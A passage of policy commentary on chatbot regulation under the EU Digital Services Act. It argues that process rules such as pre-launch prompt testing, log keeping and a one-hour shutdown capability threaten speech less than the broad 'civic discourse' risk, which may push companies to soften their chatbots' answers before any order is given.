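Rules about process carry less of this risk than orders about particular statements. A regulator can require a company to test a new prompt before launch, keep its logs and be able to switch the chatbot off within an hour, without deciding which opinions are acceptable. The DSA mostly consists of such rules, but its list of risks includes negative effects on "civic discourse", a phrase broad enough for an official to use against almost any chatbot with strong political views. A company that wants to avoid a fine may soften its chatbot's answers before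 anyone orders it to, and no court would then review the change.
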